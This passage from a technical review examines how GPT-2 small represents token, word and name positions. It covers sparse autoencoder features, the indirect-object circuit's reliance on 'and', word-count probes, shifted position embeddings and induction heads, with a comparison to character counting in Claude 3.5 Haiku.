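which peaks twice per cycle even though the model contains only the original wave. In addition, these SAEs were trained on short sequences, so most of the 1,024 positions lie outside the range they learned.

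The same experiments suggest that an SAE's features depend heavily on its training text. For SAEs with 12,288 features at layer 8, about 55% of features had a close match when only the random starting weights changed, compared with between 6% and 29% when the training text changed. These figures cover all features, so position features could be more stable than the rest.

### A list of ranges or a curve?

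A list of labels for position features leaves out how the features are arranged, even if every label is accurate. For example, "positions 20 to 29" and "positions 30 to 39" are neighbouring parts of a smooth curve in the position embedding table. This arrangement could allow a head to look back a fixed distance by using the same rotation at every position.

This objection is strongest at layer 0. The SAE's input there comes straight from the table, so GPT-2 can't have computed the boundaries between ranges. They reflect how the SAE divides up a curve, and an SAE with more features would probably divide it more finely. The features' directions still follow the curve when plotted, so the geometry is lost only if we replace those directions with labels.

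Later in the model, the ranges are less distinct. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* trained SAEs on the queries and keys of L4H11, the main previous-token head. Most features are spread over 10 to 20 positions, and only positions 0 and 1 consistently have clear features. Changing the number of features from 128 to 16,384 did not make the features more distinct. But in a two-layer model without MLPs, the same method found a feature for almost every one of 128 positions, and the query feature for position 40 matched the key feature for position 39.

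Although the features are broad, they reproduce L4H11's attention to the previous token well. Overlapping features can locate a token precisely if their strengths change gradually with position, so a feature's width is a poor guide to how precisely a head can use position. The features align only weakly with the original position embeddings, which fits the evidence that L4H11 relies on position information from earlier heads.

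SAE features can also track position without each covering a range of positions. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with no learned position embeddings. Some of these features track the distance from the start of the input, and others the distance from the start of the paragraph or sentence. Frequently active features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a feature's activation can't be negative and an SAE therefore needs two features to represent both directions along a line.

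Sun and colleagues counted a feature as a position feature if it had an absolute rank correlation above 0.4 with one of these distances. A sine wave with two full cycles over the window has a rank correlation of at most 0.38 with position, so their test would miss a feature that followed GPT-2's helix. How researchers search for position features therefore partly determines which kinds they find.

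### What happens when neurons or features are removed

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied universal neurons in five retrained copies of GPT-2 small. Setting the outputs of all universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially. Removing all the other neurons had little effect, even though they make up about 95% of the total. Among the universal neurons, those in the first layer mattered most.

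The first layer contains position neurons and many universal neurons that respond to a single word or word fragment. Nandan and colleagues removed both kinds together, so their result does not show how much the position neurons contribute. Gurnee and colleagues tested neurons that control attention to the first token, as described earlier, but did not remove position neurons.

The measured effect of removing a neuron also depends on the method of removal. Researchers often replace a neuron's output with its average over many texts, to avoid giving the model unusual activations. If they take a separate average for each position, the output of a neuron that depends only on position doesn't change, so the neuron will wrongly appear to do nothing. Averaging over all positions removes the position signal but keeps the neuron's typical contribution.

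Ran-Milo and colleagues moved the attention sink by swapping whole vectors after the first MLP. This is only indirect evidence that GPT-2 small uses the position signals its neurons write, because the swap did not isolate the output of particular neurons.

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, using an SAE trained on a network that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes. Many of the SAE's features respond to a particular region of space. Removing one of these features made parts of the shape disappear from its region and reappear elsewhere. Replacing it with the feature for another region moved those parts there without changing their form.

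At layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the same test would add little, because swapping two position features is almost the same as swapping two rows of the position embedding table. The test would be more informative in later layers, because it could show whether heads respond to the position a feature represents or to other information the SAE has combined with it.

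## Tracking words, names and long distances

The position table encodes each token's place in the sequence, but words and names also have an order. A token may belong to the third word of a sentence, or a name may be the second of two, and neither fact follows from the token's position alone. An *emergent position* is a representation of such an order that the model computes. GPT-2 small passes on a signal of this kind when it distinguishes two names, although the signal depends largely on the word "and". A probe can also recover word positions from the model's activations, but nobody has shown that the model uses them. The evidence for emergent positions over hundreds of tokens is even weaker.

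### Where the repeated name stood

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small makes this choice in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They measured the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

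The model chooses the name in three steps. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 attend to the first "John", while the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the token after it. At the end of the sentence, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 attend to the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads wrote there. Their output makes L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary", and these three heads copy the name they attend to into the prediction.

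The four middle heads could do this by passing on the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (the second of the two names). To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences, recorded the four heads' outputs, and inserted them into the run on the original sentence. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name but reverses its place. If random names replace "Mary" and "John", the place stays the same and the name signal becomes useless. Six combinations gave these logit differences:

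| Name signal | Original place | Reversed place |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the place alone is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, while reversing the name alone only halves its preference for the right one. Wang and colleagues summarised the table as

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

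where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original place and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same formula as its model of the task. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average, so a small constant would improve the fit. It would stand for a preference for the correct name that doesn't depend on either signal.

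The place signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Wang and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with ones from sentences where the place was reversed. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the four middle heads directly. Outputs from sentences with other names in the same places caused less than 8% of that fall, so the middle heads probably get the name itself from the second "John", where they attend.

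The signal does not encode the token's absolute position. Wang and colleagues replaced the middle heads' outputs with those from sentences with longer openings, which shifted both copies of the name by the same amount, and the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). They guessed that the heads pass on the distance between the two copies, but left the question open.

### The word "and"

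In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal with sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of whole attention layers. They removed the layer 5 features one at a time at the second copy of the name. Hundreds of features were active there at least once, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Two of them respond to a repeated token whose earlier copy came just before "and", and the third responds to a repeated token whose earlier copy came just after "and".

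This suggested that the signal is the name's place relative to "and", rather than a position or a distance. To test this, Kissane and colleagues changed almost everything else in the sentence, using random names and adding filler text at the front and between the two copies. They then took the layer 5 and 6 attention outputs at the second copy and inserted them into the original run. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero. The extra filler should have changed any signal for the distance between copies, so Wang and colleagues' guess was probably wrong.

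The 93% result would also be consistent with a more general signal, such as "this was the second name in the sentence", because the changes kept the order of the names. In a second test, changing only "and" to "alongside" left just 43% even though it also kept the order, which is evidence against a more general signal. Five other replacements for "and" gave between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus").

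The 43% doesn't show that a general name-order signal accounts for the rest, because zeroing the attention outputs also removes the information that the name is a repeat, while "alongside" leaves it intact. "Plus", which means nearly the same as "and", preserves much more than the other words do, so the features may respond to a family of similar words. A related feature in layer 3 also responds to "or".

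Induction heads could pick up part of this signal. In "John and Mary went to the store, John", the token after the first "John" is "and", so an induction head attending there can copy information about "and" directly. In "Mary and John went to the store, John", the token after the first "John" is "went", so information about the earlier "and" must arrive by another route, perhaps through a previous-token head. L2H2 and L4H11, the previous-token heads from the earlier interventions, feed the induction heads in this task. The position table can therefore contribute to the signal by helping heads find neighbouring words, even though the signal isn't a token position.

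Kissane and colleagues also traced how L9H9 uses the layer 5 features after they pass through L8H6. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in this part of its attention score for the second name. The features on the attended side respond to names that follow "and". The pairs lower the second name's score if the repeated name came after "and" and raise it if the repeated name came before, so the model sometimes finds the answer by raising the answer's own score. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) independently describes a feature for a name after "and" that helps the copying heads find the answer, but only when the answer is the second name.

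### Reading the number of a word

Wang and colleagues' result also led Nanda (2023) to look for word positions. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, he pointed out that a model will often need to attend to the previous word, which may span one or more tokens. To see whether GPT-2 small tracks which word a token belongs to, he spent a few hours training a probe on its residual stream after layer 3.

Each prompt began with the same 19 or so tokens, ending in a line break and "When". Seven random lowercase words followed, each one to three tokens long. At the last token of each word, the probe had to predict whether that word was the first, second or later one. Nanda trained the probe on 10,000 examples and tested it on words that were not in the training data.

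He did not record the overall accuracy, which would be hard to interpret anyway because token position alone is a strong clue to the right answer. If all three word lengths are equally likely, a classifier given only the position could pick the right word about 55% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Comparing tokens at the same position gives better evidence. The probe's predictions for these tokens still leaned clearly towards the correct word, so it was using more than token position.

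The probe may still not be reading a count of words. Nanda pointed out that GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word, so if a word's last token starts with a space, that token must be the whole word. At a given token position, a one-token word makes it more likely that the text so far contains more words. The probe could use this clue without any count. Comparing a three-token word followed by a one-token word with three words of one, two and one tokens would help test this. The fourth token is a whole word in both sequences, but it is the second word in one and the third in the other.

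The probe did worse on later words. Nanda suspected that a head counts from a nearby full stop or line break. Suppose it gives that anchor a score of 3, each token that begins a word a score of 1, and everything else almost no attention. After $n$ words, the share of attention on word beginnings is

$$\frac{n e^1}{e^3 + n e^1} \approx \frac{n}{n+7.4}.$$

This rises from 12% after one word to 21% after two, but only from 45% after six to 49% after seven. The signal fades as the count grows, much like the $1/n$ signal from attention to the first token. An MLP could then turn the different strengths into a separate direction for each word.

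But the probe would do worse on later words even if it used only token position. The first word can end only at the first three positions after the prefix, whereas the possible end points of later words increasingly overlap. By the same calculation as above, a position-only classifier would get every first word right but fewer than 40% of the fifth and sixth words. The last word would be easier again, because its possible end points overlap only with those of earlier words. The decline therefore isn't good evidence for counting from an anchor.

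Nanda also considered whether the probe simply reads how strongly a head has attended to word beginnings, without the model representing each word separately. This could explain even the correct guesses for the middle words if the probe compares scores for all seven words at once, although Nanda thought it could not. Let $x$ be a single number that rises with the word count, and let the probe give word $k$ the score $kx - k^2/2$. The word whose number is nearest to $x$ then always gets the highest score, even if it is in the middle.

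### From random words to real sentences

Baldwin and Newkirk (2024) repeated the experiment with ten random words in *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, a student project at Northwestern University. Their probe reached about 75% accuracy after layer 3, compared with 10% for guessing. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.99 for the first word to 0.48 for the ninth, then rose to 0.77 for the tenth. Token position alone would produce this pattern. They took their words from a list of the 10,000 most common in English. Many of these are probably single tokens in GPT-2, and the more single-token words are used, the more closely word number follows token position.

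They then turned to natural text. Since some sentences run to over 100 words, they divided positions within a sentence into groups of about equal size and trained the probe to predict the group:

| Text | 5 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Brown corpus (mixed English prose) | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Presidential speeches | 63.9% | 44.8% |

On a randomly initialised model, the probe did no better than guessing. This shows that training made the information easier to read, but not that the model computed it from words, because the trained model also has a smooth, easily readable position table that a random one lacks. A better control would be to run the same probe on the trained model's input vectors, before any layer has processed them.

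Real sentences also contain clues that random words lack. A capitalised word is often the first, and a full stop is usually the last. Baldwin and Newkirk noticed that a GPT-2 medium probe trained on the Brown corpus mistook digits for the beginnings of sentences, so it responded to token type. But another probe's signal for sentence openings rose at the start of successive sentences in one passage and not after the full stops in "George R. R. Martin". Neither absolute position nor full stops alone can easily explain that, though it is only one example.

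### Starting a sentence further along

If GPT-2 used only the distances between tokens, it should process a sentence in the same way wherever the sentence starts. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, tested this by feeding models the same tokens with later position vectors. For a shift of $k$, the input becomes

$$x_i = e_i + p_{i+k}.$$

With a shift of 100, words that normally get position vectors 2, 3 and 4 get 102, 103 and 104 instead. The distances between the words don't change, and no extra text comes before them. Sinha and colleagues kept a special token at the model's normal first position, so the shift did not remove GPT-2's unusual position 0 vector or the attention sink that depends on it.

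Sinha and colleagues used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GPT-2 small was among the models whose accuracy dropped markedly as the shift grew, but they plotted its scores without giving exact values.

They also recorded which shift made each sentence most probable under each model. They report that more than 70% of sentences were most probable with no shift in "GPT2", but this figure appears to belong to GPT-2 medium. In the separate plot for GPT-2 small, the best shifts also tend towards zero, though the scale is marked only up to 20%.

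The shift also changed how GPT-2 small's heads attend. Sinha and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head attends on 5,000 sentences. In every layer, the results at shifts of 100, 200 and 300 differed substantially from those at the normal position. The heads' attention therefore depends on more than the distance between tokens, at least under these conditions.

However, a causal model never sees this kind of input in training, where a token at position 300 always has 300 tokens before it. In the shifted input it may have only five, so the position table indicates a late position while the causal mask indicates an early one. This conflict could cause the damage. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why causal models did worse. RoBERTa, which has no causal mask, was much less affected.

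Wang and colleagues' longer openings avoid this conflict because real text fills the earlier positions. The name signal was unaffected, but that test moved the sentence only a short way and examined only four heads. This finding is compatible with the shift results, because GPT-2 small can use signals that don't depend on absolute position for one task and still depend on absolute position elsewhere. The model's tolerance of averaged position embeddings, described earlier, is also compatible with the shift results, since averaging small groups moves each vector only a few places.

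### Recall at different distances

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, retrained models with GPT-2 small's architecture, multiplying the position table's vectors by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 before adding them to the token embeddings. On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, all five models ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.7 or 19.8. A model of this kind can therefore learn to predict text about as well without a position table as with one, in line with what Haviv and colleagues found.

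To study recall, Mistry and colleagues gave each model 500 common tokens in random order, followed by the same 500 tokens again. For each token in the second block, they measured a head's scores for the tokens around its earlier copy. A *lag* of 0 is the copy itself, and a lag of +1 is the token after it, where an induction head should attend. They then examined heads whose scores were highest at +1 among nearby lags:

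| Strength of position table | Heads selected | Average time constant (tokens) | Average slope per token of lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 29.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 2.0 | 0.0034 |
| 1 | 20 | 3.1 | 0.0029 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 3.8 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 13 | 34.1 | 0.0053 |

The time constant describes how quickly the peak fades at later lags. With a constant of 3.1, the extra score falls to 37% of its starting value after about three tokens and to 4% after ten. At normal strength, these heads therefore find a copy about 500 tokens back and attend to the tokens close to it. A head can do this without measuring the distance to the copy. GPT-2 small's own induction heads have nearly uniform kernels, which suit the same kind of matching.

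The slope is the better candidate for a long-range position signal. Mistry and colleagues excluded the 50 lags on either side of the copy when fitting it, so it describes a trend over hundreds of tokens. At normal strength, a token 300 places later gets a score about 0.9 higher. If these scores enter the softmax unchanged, that multiplies its attention by about 2.4.

This trend may not reflect distance. Tokens at later lags are closer to the current token, but they also tend to have higher position numbers. A head that favours high position numbers regardless of the current token, as the query bias does in GPT-2 small's layer 0, would produce the same slope. If that preference rises linearly with position, moving both blocks along the window together would not separate the two explanations, because it would add the same constant to every score and leave the attention weights unchanged. A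 better test would change only the current token's position vector. The slope does depend on the position table, since it was zero in the selected heads of the model without one. Some other heads in that model still slightly favoured recent tokens, which Mistry and colleagues attribute to the causal mask.

The Wikitext models are also poor substitutes for OpenAI's GPT-2 small. The selected heads' average induction score, the share of attention on the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, was only 0.0024, compared with 0.0007 before training. In a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, it reached 0.05. That model's heads had more complicated curves over long lags, so Mistry and colleagues did not calculate slopes or time constants for it. Their models' position tables also differ from GPT-2's, because clear oscillations appeared only when they doubled the table's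 strength.

In a final test, the models received 500 random tokens followed by one token from the middle of the list. Training made the models about ten times as likely to continue with the token that had followed it in the list. Switching off the strongest induction heads, about 5% of all heads, removed this preference, while switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. The models therefore rely largely on induction heads to predict the token that came next. This requires information about the order of tokens around the earlier copy, but not about how far back that copy is.

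### A counting mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, computes and uses a different kind of position, the number of characters since the last line break. Predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width requires this count. Counting tokens isn't enough because they differ in length, so many heads in the early layers add up these lengths to get the character count. The count lies on a twisted curve in the residual stream, and six directions capture 95% of the variance among the average vectors for 150 different counts. Later heads rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width to detect when the line is nearly full.

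The curve resembles a helix in its first three directions, as in GPT-2's position table, but here the model computes it from the text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that removing the six directions harmed predictions mainly where a line break came next, and that replacing the average vector for one count with that for another changed where the model broke the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports a similar result in a small model trained only on line breaks. Removing the character-count directions had no effect early in training but did more harm as the curve took shape. Neither study shows that GPT-2 small counts words this way. Showing that would require interventions like these as well as a successful probe.

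### What remains untested in GPT-2 small

No study described here shows that GPT-2 small represents the distance between two particular tokens hundreds of places apart. The position table contains enough information to calculate that distance, but the model may not do so. Neuron 1168, described earlier, is the closest example, but nobody has shown that a later component uses its output as a distance.

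It is also unclear which components would use such a distance. Induction heads can find a distant copy without it, and a head that gradually favours recent tokens needs only a rough measure of distance. To look for candidate distance signals, one could place the same pair of tokens at different distances, with real text in between, and train probes that can't succeed from either token's absolute position alone. One could then change the signal in one layer, without moving the tokens, to see which later heads respond.

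The work on word positions still lacks an intervention. Nanda said he had not shown that the model uses the directions his probe found, and suggested removing them to see whether heads that attend to the previous word change their behaviour. Baldwin and Newkirk also left interventions for later work. The directions could be a by-product of heads that attend to word beginnings for some other reason. If so, removing the directions would not affect attention to previous words.
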